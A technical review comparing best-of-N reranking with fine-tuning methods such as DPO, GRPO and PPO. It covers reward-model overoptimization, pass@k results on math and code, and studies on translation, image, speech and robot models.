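Online training uses scored samples to update the policy, while reranking only picks the sample with the highest score. Whether reranking gives better answers than fine-tuning depends on the scorer's training data, the number of samples and how reliably anyone can check an answer.

### How far reranking moves from the model

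Suppose the scorer never gives two responses the same score, and let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response from the model scores no higher than $y$. The best of $N$ responses scores no higher than $y$ only if all $N$ do, which happens with probability $F(y)^N$. From this, Pukdee and colleagues derive the exact probability of each response under best-of-N. When every individual response is improbable, as with long texts, it is approximately

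$$\pi_N(y \mid x) \approx N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Since $F$ is at most 1, no response becomes more than $N$ times as probable as before. Reranking therefore can't drift into text that the model would almost never write, as DPO can. The formula also gives the best policy under the penalized objective when the reward is $\log F(y)$ and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, so in principle perfect fine-tuning can reproduce best-of-N.

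The KL divergence from the original model follows from the same formula. It is the average of $\log(N F^{N-1})$ over the selected responses, for which $\log F$ averages $-1/N$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives 1.84 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for $N = 16$, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. These values are upper limits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives bounds that account for the probabilities of individual responses. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, 16 samples almost always include the better one, and the divergence is 0.69 nats instead of the formula's 1.84.

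### A scorer needs enough training data

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and used it to compare fine-tuning with reranking. They worked with GPT-3 models of 6 and 175 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, they trained a model for 20 passes over the worked solutions and let it answer each test problem once. For reranking, they did the following:

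1. They fine-tuned a generator for only two passes, because its solutions became less varied after that.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled each one by whether its final answer was correct.
3. They trained a verifier for one pass to predict these labels.
4. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

With small training sets, the verifier did not help. As the training set grew, accuracy improved faster with the verifier than with fine-tuning alone and eventually surpassed it. The 175B model reached this point with fewer training problems than the 6B model. With the full set of about 7,500 problems, the 6B model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175B model.

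Cobbe and colleagues believe that verifiers trained on few problems overfit to the correct answers. With 500 problems, a verifier would train on 50,000 labeled solutions but only 500 correct answers. It could label nearly all the solutions correctly by memorizing those answers, but this wouldn't help it on new problems.

Other experiments in the paper support this explanation. A verifier that judged only complete solutions soon began to overfit, while one that made a prediction after every token was still improving late in training. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the complete-solution verifier performed about as well as the token-level one. These results show that verifiers can overfit, but they don't show that overfitting determines the crossing point. The generator's short training may also matter, since it learns very little from two passes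 over a small dataset.

Cobbe and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on complete worked solutions, but the verifier's correctness labels came only from final answers. This difference may explain why the result seems to conflict with the argument by Swamy and colleagues that judging takes less data to learn than generating. *TinyGSM* (2023), which relied on synthetic data to make up for GSM8K's small size, describes the dataset's training examples as too few for fine-tuning but enough for a verifier that improved performance by 10%. This is consistent with the earlier curves, in which the verifier was already ahead at that size.

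Reward models for general instructions can also need a minimum amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data didn't. Unlike the 175B verifier, their larger reward models didn't start improving with much less data. The explicit rewards that Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs were 75% accurate, so the threshold isn't universal. Those rewards started from instruction-tuned models, which may explain the difference.

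### More samples also find the scorer's mistakes

Sampling more responses gives the scorer more good ones to choose from, but also more bad ones that it overrates. For the 6B verifier, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues improved accuracy further by letting the highest-scoring solutions vote on the final answer. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 solutions, and about 30 with 3,200.

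Gao and colleagues measured this effect, which they call overoptimization, by replacing human judges with a 6B "gold" reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2B policy for the smaller models' scores, using either best-of-N or PPO. The gold score first rose and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fit the gold score well:

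$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(g - h\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(g' - h' \log d)$$

The coefficients $g$ and $g'$ reflect the initial gain, and $h$ and $h'$ reflect how quickly the scorer's mistakes reduce it. For best-of-N, the peak is at $d = g/(2h)$. If $g = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$, the best $N$ is about 1,400. Doubling $h$ to 0.2 lowers the best $N$ to about 12. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

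The ranking of PPO and best-of-N reranking also changed with the amount of optimization. When both methods reached the same modest score from the small reward model, best-of-N had the higher gold score, but PPO had the higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues used mostly default PPO settings and no KL penalty, so tuning might change the point at which PPO overtakes best-of-N.

At the same KL divergence, best-of-N had gone further than fine-tuning in both its gains and its later losses. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimized. Policy changes unrelated to the reward can also increase the divergence.

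Fine-tuning without a separate reward model has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also describes how win rates change with KL for DPO and related methods.

More preference data raises the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a bound on the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons at KL divergence $K$:

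$$\text{gain} \le \sigma_r \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of true rewards and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. In their model, $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normally distributed rewards is only about $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the bound. The useful number of samples therefore grows with the amount of preference data. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound by a little under 40%.

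Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70B reward model as the ground truth and learned scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gain for each amount of data followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, although plain $\log M$ fit almost as well. The pattern was the same for both best-of-N and an idealized form of KL-penalized training that reweights a fixed pool of responses. More preference data therefore doesn't by itself reverse the order of the two methods. A reversal has to come from something the idealized version leaves out, such as how well an actual policy learns.

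### One answer or many attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer. Researchers often evaluate the trained model with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. This equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect checker. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

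Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one sample per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the base model solves 16%. If a problem counts as solved when any sample is correct, the base model leads by 52% to 50% with seven samples and by 93% to 50% with 100.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning led at one sample, but the models they were trained from overtook them as the number of samples, $k$, grew. In mathematics this usually happened at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes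 a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but reduces the number of problems it can solve overall.

The training algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, by how far each trained model's accuracy with one sample fell below the base model's with 256. On problems like those in training, the shortfalls ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points.

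A later paper, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), shows where the order changes for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives pass@k in percent for the base model, then for GRPO.

| Samples | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64.5 / 77.5 | 7.4 / 10.8 |
| 4 | 83.8 / 84.6 | 16.0 / 19.1 |
| 8 | 88.2 / 86.6 | 20.9 / 22.6 |
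| 16 | 90.8 / 88.3 | 26.4 / 26.3 |
| 256 | 96.2 / 93.0 | 53.3 / 46.7 |

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the crossing is between 4 and 8 samples. AIME 2025, a harder competition, has only 30 problems, so the difference at 256 samples is two problems.

Part of GRPO's lead at one sample may come from formatting. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models often make formatting errors, which is partly why its evaluation uses many samples per problem. Chen and colleagues found that counting a correct answer in any marked box raised the base model's scores on every benchmark.

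In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and is more likely to do so over many attempts. They used an 8B model to judge the reasoning of a 32B base model and its trained version, and counted a solution only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model led on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts $k$ up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks. There was no benefit on Minerva, which they attribute to training only on math problems with integer answers.

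Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. They checked 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems that each model answered correctly. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23. This check covers few problems, while Wen and colleagues' much larger one relies mostly on another model's judgment. Faulty reasoning may explain the crossing on AIME, but it can hardly explain the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

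Longer training is another possible answer. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies the base model did not produce even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that the gains from this method shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes began to fall.

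Chen and colleagues attribute the loss at large $k$ to training updates on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight samples is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model is already most likely to produce. Between the fifth and twentieth passes of training, pass@1 on two benchmarks combined rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

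They also found that training let the model solve some problems it previously could not, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they updated the policy only on problems where none of the eight samples was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They then designed a method that gives most weight to such problems, and it matched or exceeded the base model at 256 samples on all four benchmarks. On MATH-500, it reached 75.6% at one sample, compared with 77.5% for GRPO. The crossing therefore results from common training practice, and training can avoid it with slightly lower single-sample accuracy.

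*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. On these problems, GRPO's small groups often contain no correct solution to reinforce. Keeping the policy close to the base model on them preserved the rare solutions. Penalizing divergence from the base model equally on every problem may not work, since Yue and colleagues found that an ordinary KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

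Changing how a base model samples can also close the gap in single-answer accuracy. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) presents a procedure that favors responses with high probability under the base model, without training or an outside scorer. Its answers are about as accurate as those from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate, but each takes extra computation.

### Tasks with and without a reliable checker

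The benefit of a high pass@k to users is clearest in programming, where test cases can pick out a working program from hundreds of attempts. A base model that leads at 256 samples is therefore more useful there if the user can afford them all. In mathematics, the checker in these experiments compares the final answer with a known one, but a user with a new problem doesn't have that answer and needs a learned verifier or a vote. Pass@k can only rise with more samples, while accuracy with a learned verifier can fall, so a base model's lead in pass@k may disappear in practice.

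*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. In open-ended chat, both reranking and fine-tuning normally depend on learned preferences. Gao and colleagues used open-ended chat prompts in their experiments and found that the best N depended on how easily the scorer could be misled. Researchers also use best-of-N to test image reward models.

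Machine translation falls between these cases because it has no exact checker but has learned metrics that agree fairly well with human judgment. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compared reranking with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which picks the candidate that agrees best with the other candidates according to a chosen metric. Reranking did slightly better overall. MBR gave the best results on the metric it optimized but did worse on others, which suggests the same kind of exploitation.

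Other translation work moves the scorer's information into the model. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) tagged the training translations with estimated quality, then prompted the trained model for a high-quality translation. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) added a quality predictor to the 7B translation model Tower and used it while the model was generating the translation. To compare this method with reranking, the study selected translations with one metric and evaluated them with two others that also used a human reference translation. MetricX is the fairer test of the two, because the other, XCOMET-XXL, is a larger relative of the selection metric. Selecting and evaluating with the same metric gives reranking an advantage over fine-tuning that people reading the translations may not notice.

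### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Several methods train a model to produce in one attempt the kind of response that reranking would have selected from N samples. Pukdee and colleagues list some that train on a fixed set of selected responses and others that repeat the sampling as the policy improves. They also cite a proof by Gui and colleagues that best-of-N has the highest possible win rate against the original model for a given KL divergence from that model, which makes it a sensible target for training.

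However, the effect of more samples depends on how they are used. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt and trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Increasing the number of samples did not steadily improve the results, and it lowered the win rate of the instruction-tuned Llama.

The cause was mainly the choice of loser. With the highest-scoring of 200 samples as the winner, the instruction-tuned Llama had a length-adjusted win rate of 43.1% when the loser was the worst response and 48.1% when the loser was about two standard deviations below the mean. Pairs of the best and worst responses also gave the lowest training loss, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Researchers who used only those pairs could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning can't benefit from more samples.

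### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

One unit here is the computation needed to generate one response. Training on a response takes about three units, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps, with 1,024 problems per step and eight responses per problem, or about 1.15 million responses. Generating and training on each response took about four units, so the run took about 4.6 million units.

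If checking is free, best-of-16 takes 16 units per query and the fine-tuned model takes one. Fine-tuning saves 15 units per query, so it becomes cheaper after

$$\frac{4{,}590{,}000}{15} \approx 306{,}000 \text{ queries}$$

The table shows how this number changes under other assumptions. A learned scorer is as large as the model and takes one unit per response. All responses have the same length.

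| Fine-tuning method | Extra one-off cost | Saved per query | Cheaper after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, free checker | 4.59 million | 15 | 306,000 queries |
| GRPO stopped after five passes, free checker | 1.15 million | 15 | 76,000 queries |
| GRPO, learned scorer | 5.73 million | 31 | 185,000 queries |
| Imitating best-of-16 on 60,000 prompts | 2.10 million | 31 | 68,000 queries |
| DPO on 60,000 existing pairs | 0.12 million | 31 | 3,900 queries |

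DPO needs so few queries because reranking would require training a scorer on the same pairs, which takes almost as much compute as DPO itself. For GRPO and imitation, both fine-tuning and reranking need the scorer, so the compute used to train it doesn't affect the comparison.

These figures cover cost but not accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' results on MATH-500, GRPO reached 77.5% with one sample. With a perfect checker, the base model would reach 76.2% with best-of-2, 83.8% with best-of-4 and 90.8% with best-of-16, so three samples are enough to beat GRPO's single answer. Fine-tuning saves only two units per query against best-of-3, so it takes about 2.3 million queries to become cheaper. With an imperfect scorer, reranking would need more samples for the same accuracy, and fine-tuning would become cheaper after fewer queries.

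Training can also cost more than a count of operations suggests, because a developer has to pay for any tuning beforehand and for runs that fall short. Wen and colleagues spent over two weeks on 32 GPUs, more than 10,000 GPU-hours, trying to reproduce a published training run. They reached about 44% accuracy instead of the 50% or more originally reported.

Most of the comparisons don't match total computation. Cobbe and colleagues compared 100 generations with one, while Yue and colleagues gave both models the same number of samples but didn't count the computation used in training. A fair test would fix the total computation for training and use, choose the best number of samples for each method within that limit, and repeat the comparison for different numbers of queries. It should also include reranking after fine-tuning. On MATH-500, with 16 samples and a perfect checker, GRPO followed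 by reranking scored 88.3%, less than reranking alone, while Chen and colleagues' modified training scored 91.6%.

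## Images, speech and other media

Few images or recordings have a single correct version that a program could check, so developers of image and speech models rely mostly on learned scorers, as is also common in translation and open-ended chat. They also use the same techniques, chiefly DPO and GRPO, but published comparisons have produced conflicting results about which of the two is better.

### Rewards, pairs and probabilities outside text

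Image scorers such as HPS, ImageReward and PickScore learn from people's choices between images to rate how attractive an image is and how well it matches the prompt. Some properties are easier to check. An object detector can count the giraffes in a picture, and a speech recognizer can transcribe a recording so that a program can count the errors. But these checks cover only part of what people want. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations often overestimate progress because they favor good-looking images over correct structure, timing and causality.

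Preference pairs are also scarcer. A robot, for example, rarely makes two attempts from exactly the same starting position. Researchers therefore often sample several outputs from the model, score them, and pair the best with the worst. DPO then depends on a scorer as much as GRPO does. Comparing the two methods mostly shows which makes better use of the same scores, which is little help in choosing between explicit and implicit rewards.

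Both methods normally need the probability of an output under the model. Some image models generate a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, so the formulas for text apply unchanged. Diffusion and flow models gradually turn noise into an image. The probability of their output is harder to compute, so they need modified versions of both methods.

### DPO and GRPO on Janus-Pro

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and GRPO on Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token. Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of detailed scene descriptions. GRPO sampled four images per prompt from the current policy and learned from all four scores. DPO sampled four images per prompt from the starting model and used the best and worst as a preference pair. Computing time was nearly equal, at 2.99 hours for DPO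 and 2.92 for GRPO with the HPS scorer.

The evaluation used T2I-CompBench itself (in-domain) and GenEval (out-of-domain), whose short prompts begin with "a photo of". The table lists DPO's score before GRPO's.

| Reward | T2I-CompBench | GenEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 38.56 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 53.90 / 50.49 | 77.31 / 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 / 49.76 | 77.67 / 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 / 48.01 | 80.03 / 80.99 |
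| Fine-tuned image judge | 55.10 / 53.11 | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own metrics | 57.81 / 50.01 | 78.86 / 79.44 |
| Average after training | 55.3 / 50.3 | 78.5 / 79.7 |

DPO leads by 5.0 points in-domain, and GRPO leads by 1.25 points out-of-domain. Tong and colleagues report these average leads as 11.53% and 1.14%. The 11.53% is probably a relative difference, since DPO's relative lead is 11.6% across the four rewards used in both tests, although it is 10% across all five. The 1.14% matches neither GRPO's 1.25-point lead nor its relative lead of 1.6%.

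The in-domain lead is consistent, but GRPO's lead on GenEval is close to the noise level. GenEval has 553 prompts, normally with four images each, so the difference between two overall scores would have a standard error of about 1.1 points if the images were independent. The four gaps range from 0.6 to 1.9 points, so none is convincing alone, and their average is about two standard errors from zero. Tong and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds. However, GRPO led on GenEval in 11 of their 12 comparisons, including those with more data or samples, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the lead.

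The small overall gap also hides larger differences in both directions. This table averages the four rewards for three of GenEval's six categories.

| GenEval category | Before training | DPO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | 54.4 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Position | 76.3 | 72.2 | 80.2 |
| Giving each object its own color | 63.5 | 70.1 | 63.9 |

DPO made the model worse at counting and positioning objects but better at assigning colors. Color, shape and texture make up half of the average score on T2I-CompBench, and DPO's lead was largest in these categories, at 5 to 10 points. Part of the reversal may therefore come from the skills each benchmark measures rather than from how familiar the prompts are. This can't explain all of it, because DPO also led by 3 points on spatial relations in-domain.

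DPO may also have moved the policy further from the starting model. Tong and colleagues matched the two methods on computing time but not on KL divergence. A larger change could produce both the bigger gain on familiar prompts and the damage elsewhere. Comparing the methods at several KL divergences from the starting model would test this.

### More prompts, samples and rounds

Tong and colleagues then scaled up each method in three ways, using HPS as the reward. DPO's score again comes first.

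| Setting | T2I-CompBench | GenEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,600 prompts, 4 images each | 53.90 / 50.49 | 77.31 / 79.18 |
| Twice the prompts | 54.12 / 50.67 | 78.88 / 80.28 |
| Three times the prompts | 54.30 / 51.11 | 79.25 / 78.21 |
| 8 images per prompt | 55.17 / 51.06 | 79.2 / 80.29 |
| 16 images per prompt | 52.85 / 51.99 | 75.30 / 78.50 |
| First repeated round | 55.07 / 50.71 | 77.63 / 79.35 |
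| Third repeated round | 55.28 / 51.45 | 77.45 / 78.21 |

(For DPO with 8 images, the published overall GenEval score repeats the in-domain figure of 55.17 by mistake. The category scores average 79.2.)

With three times the prompts, DPO overtook GRPO on GenEval. The change in ranking could be real, since more varied pairs might stop DPO from overfitting to a narrow set of preferences, as Tong and colleagues suggest. But DPO led by only 1.0 point, with one run of each method. GRPO's score had also risen by a point with twice the original prompts, then fallen by two with three times as many, which looks as much like noise as a trend.

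Sampling more images steadily improved GRPO in-domain. DPO improved with 8 images but got worse with 16, when its in-domain lead fell to 0.9 points. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that pairing the best and worst of many text samples could hurt DPO. Repeated rounds with fresh pairs helped DPO more on T2I-CompBench than tripling the prompts, but gave no lasting gain on GenEval.

The choice of scorer also mattered out-of-domain. Both methods got their best GenEval scores with UnifiedReward, which was also the best scorer for reranking. Choosing the best of four images gave GenEval scores of 82.1 to 84.5, depending on the scorer, all higher than those of the fine-tuned models.

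### How DPO and GRPO work on diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model removes noise over many steps, and countless paths can lead to the same image. Its probability is a total over all these paths, which is impractical to compute. Diffusion-DPO, introduced by Wallace and colleagues, avoids the problem by applying the DPO derivation to a whole path instead of the final image. If $x_T$ is the initial noise, $x_0$ the finished image and $c$ the prompt, the reward becomes

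$$r(x_0,c) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} + \text{a term that depends only on } c$$

The last term cancels within a pair, as it does for text. Each step follows a normal distribution around the model's prediction $\mu$, so for the trained policy each term in the sum is

$$\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-1}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

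This is positive when the policy predicts the step more accurately than the reference policy. DPO therefore trains the policy to improve on the reference policy's denoising more for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

Computing every step for every pair would be slow, so training uses one random step at a time. By Jensen's inequality, this minimizes an upper bound on the DPO loss. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) derives an online version in the same way for flow models that work with discrete tokens.

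GRPO has a different problem with ordinary flow models. These models learn a velocity $v$ that carries noise towards an image, and once the initial noise is chosen, the result is fixed. The steps have no randomness for GRPO to explore and no convenient probability for its clipped update. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by adding noise at every step:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

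Here $t$ runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The second term in the brackets compensates for the added noise, so in theory the noise doesn't change the distribution of images at each time. Each step now has a normal distribution with a known mean, so GRPO can compute how much more or less probable an update makes that step.

The noise level needs tuning because too little slowed learning and too much ruined the images. Liu and colleagues also found that training with 10 steps per image instead of 40 was over four times faster, without lowering the final reward. Some other methods avoid computing the exact probability. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that estimates the ratio from the model's ordinary training loss.

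### GRPO against DPO on flow models

Liu and colleagues compared update rules on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using the same group size and rewards for every method. Offline DPO learned from images generated by the fixed starting model, while online DPO updated its image-generating model every 40 steps. GRPO did best on both human-preference scores and composition, followed by online DPO and then offline DPO.

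Online DPO outperforms offline DPO here, as it does in the text results. A possible reason, given in *MixGRPO* (2025), is that training on fixed pairs can gradually move an image model away from its original data distribution. The remaining difference between online DPO and GRPO is harder to explain. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) describes both as the same cycle of sampling, comparing and updating. But DPO uses only the best and worst image in each group, while GRPO uses all of them.

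These tests were in-domain, so they contradict the result on Janus-Pro, where DPO led in-domain. Group size may explain part of the difference, since the main Flow-GRPO experiments used 24 images per prompt and Tong and colleagues used four. Training length may also matter. In *dFlowGRPO*, the PickScore reward rose faster with online DPO than with GRPO at first, but online DPO's score declined steadily after 700 steps. A short run would then favor DPO, and the Janus-Pro runs took only about three hours. These explanations are guesses, because the experiments also used different models and rewards.

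None of these comparisons covers video. Liu and colleagues expect their method to extend to it, but note that generating video takes far more compute and that the reward would have to balance realism, smoothness and coherence.

### Vision-language models that answer in text

Models that take an image as input and answer in text have ordinary token probabilities, so DPO needs no modification. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with SFT on the same 20,000 examples. SFT used only the preferred answer to each question, while DPO also used the rejected one. The language models ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and the image encoders from 86 million to 1 billion.

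DPO led most clearly on tasks that depend on seeing detail. With one of the encoders, its lead was 4.2 points on reading text and charts and 2.4 on other visual tasks. On questions that depend more on knowledge, it led by only about 0.3 points. The order didn't change as the data grew from 3,000 to 40,000 examples. DPO with 3,000 examples scored 60.4, while SFT with 40,000 scored 59.5.

In text, Raghavendra and colleagues found SFT better below about 1,000 examples, so even this study's smallest dataset may have been above that threshold. Its models had also already been trained on 3.2 million image-and-text examples, including questions and dialogue, so they needed SFT less to learn how to answer.

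Song and colleagues took the image encoders out of trained models and tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. Encoders from DPO-trained models classified the photographs up to 2 points more accurately than those from SFT-trained models. The preference data therefore changed how the models process images, as well as how they phrase answers.

*AD4EDU* (2026) tested models that describe university lectures for people who can't see the slides, and found that adding DPO after SFT brought no improvement. In direct comparisons on 150 lecture moments, the intervals for SFT's win rate were 39% to 71% and 47% to 78%, which are too wide to rule out a moderate advantage for either method. The comparisons used a text-only configuration.

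There is also evidence about GRPO, but not about how it ranks against DPO. In *SFT or RL?* (2025), GRPO alone gave better results on visual reasoning than SFT followed by GRPO. SFT before DPO did help in text, but those experiments began with base models that couldn't yet write in the required format, so the two findings may not conflict. *S-GRPO* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning did well in the training domain but damaged general abilities, while its own method preserved them.

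### Speech and the choice of reward

Two speech studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about DPO and GRPO. *Align2Speak* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2025) compared a 380-million-parameter English model trained with GRPO to a version trained with offline DPO on the same prompts. The rewards measured transcription errors and similarity to the target speaker's voice. The study tested both models with and without guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence during generation.

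| Method | Character errors | Speaker similarity | Predicted naturalness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.89% | 0.667 | 4.40 |
| GRPO | 0.56% | 0.759 | 4.39 |
| DPO with guidance | 0.55% | 0.729 | 4.41 |
| GRPO with guidance | 0.53% | 0.783 | 4.40 |

GRPO clearly leads in speaker similarity, where the 95% intervals do not overlap. It also makes fewer errors, but this advantage nearly disappears with guidance. The intervals measure variation between repeated generations from one trained model, not between training runs. The comparison also can't separate the effect of GRPO's update rule from the effect of using fresh samples.

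In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found that DPO worked better than GRPO on Korean call-center speech. Their GRPO reward combined transcription errors with a likelihood score, both from the speech recognizer Whisper, so it did not measure prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. For DPO, people labeled 200 new pairs in each of three rounds. Listeners then compared recordings from nine systems, and the researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess.

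| Model | Character errors | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| GRPO | 2.20% | 754 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |

GRPO made the fewest errors but had the lowest rating, because its speech had become monotonous. It was rated 436 points below the second round of DPO, which implies that listeners would prefer DPO about 92% of the time. DPO's improvement on the starting model is much less certain. Its second round led by 40 points, which implies a 56% preference, and the 596 votes gave each system only about 130 comparisons on average. After rounds 1 and 3, DPO was rated below the starting model.

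Shin and colleagues attribute GRPO's failure to the reward rather than the algorithm. Their design supports this only indirectly, because they never trained GRPO on human preferences or DPO on the automatic reward. Both studies are consistent with GRPO doing better on whatever its reward measures. Hussain and colleagues measured naturalness with an automatic predictor instead of listeners, so they might have missed a similar loss of prosody.

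The source of the preferred recordings can also change a ranking. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared DPO with other offline methods, including APO-zero and NCA, which act on the preferred and rejected responses separately. In each pair, the rejected recording came from the model being trained, and the preferred one was either a real recording or one generated by a stronger speech model. The table gives word error rates in percent on one of the paper's two test sets.

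| Model and winners | Before training | DPO | APO-zero | NCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CosyVoice, real speech | 3.87 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 3.76 |
| CosyVoice, synthetic speech | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.62 |
| GPT-SoVITS, real speech | 9.50 | 18.12 | 11.78 | 9.71 |
| GPT-SoVITS, synthetic speech | 9.50 | 7.54 | 6.73 | 7.20 |

With CosyVoice, DPO was the worst of these three methods when the winners were real recordings, but tied with the best when they were synthetic. This may be partly because CosyVoice has to convert speech into its own tokens before learning from it. After conversion, real recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility over CosyVoice's own speech, while synthetic speech kept its advantage. With GPT-SoVITS, DPO improved greatly but still had the highest error rate of the three. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 0.05-point gap between DPO and APO-zero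 is too small to separate them.

Vu and colleagues also tried preferred responses that began with the better recording and continued with the model's own speech. Evidence from text suggests that DPO should work better when responses are closer to the model's own. For CosyVoice, these mixed responses lowered the error rate from 4.59% to 4.26% with real recordings, but raised it from 3.27% to 4.27% with synthetic ones. The procedure also replaced the rejected responses halfway through, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using preferred responses closer to the model's own.

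### Robots

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it in a container. The checkable reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. PPO outperformed both GRPO and DPO, with two seeds per experiment.

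PPO's lead over DPO agrees with most of the text results, but its lead over GRPO is more unusual. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues found little difference between PPO and GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's advantage estimates become unstable because every movement changes the situation the robot faces next. PPO's value model can estimate the likely outcome from each new situation, while GRPO only compares whole attempts. They did not test this explanation directly, and they tuned PPO's design more thoroughly than GRPO's.

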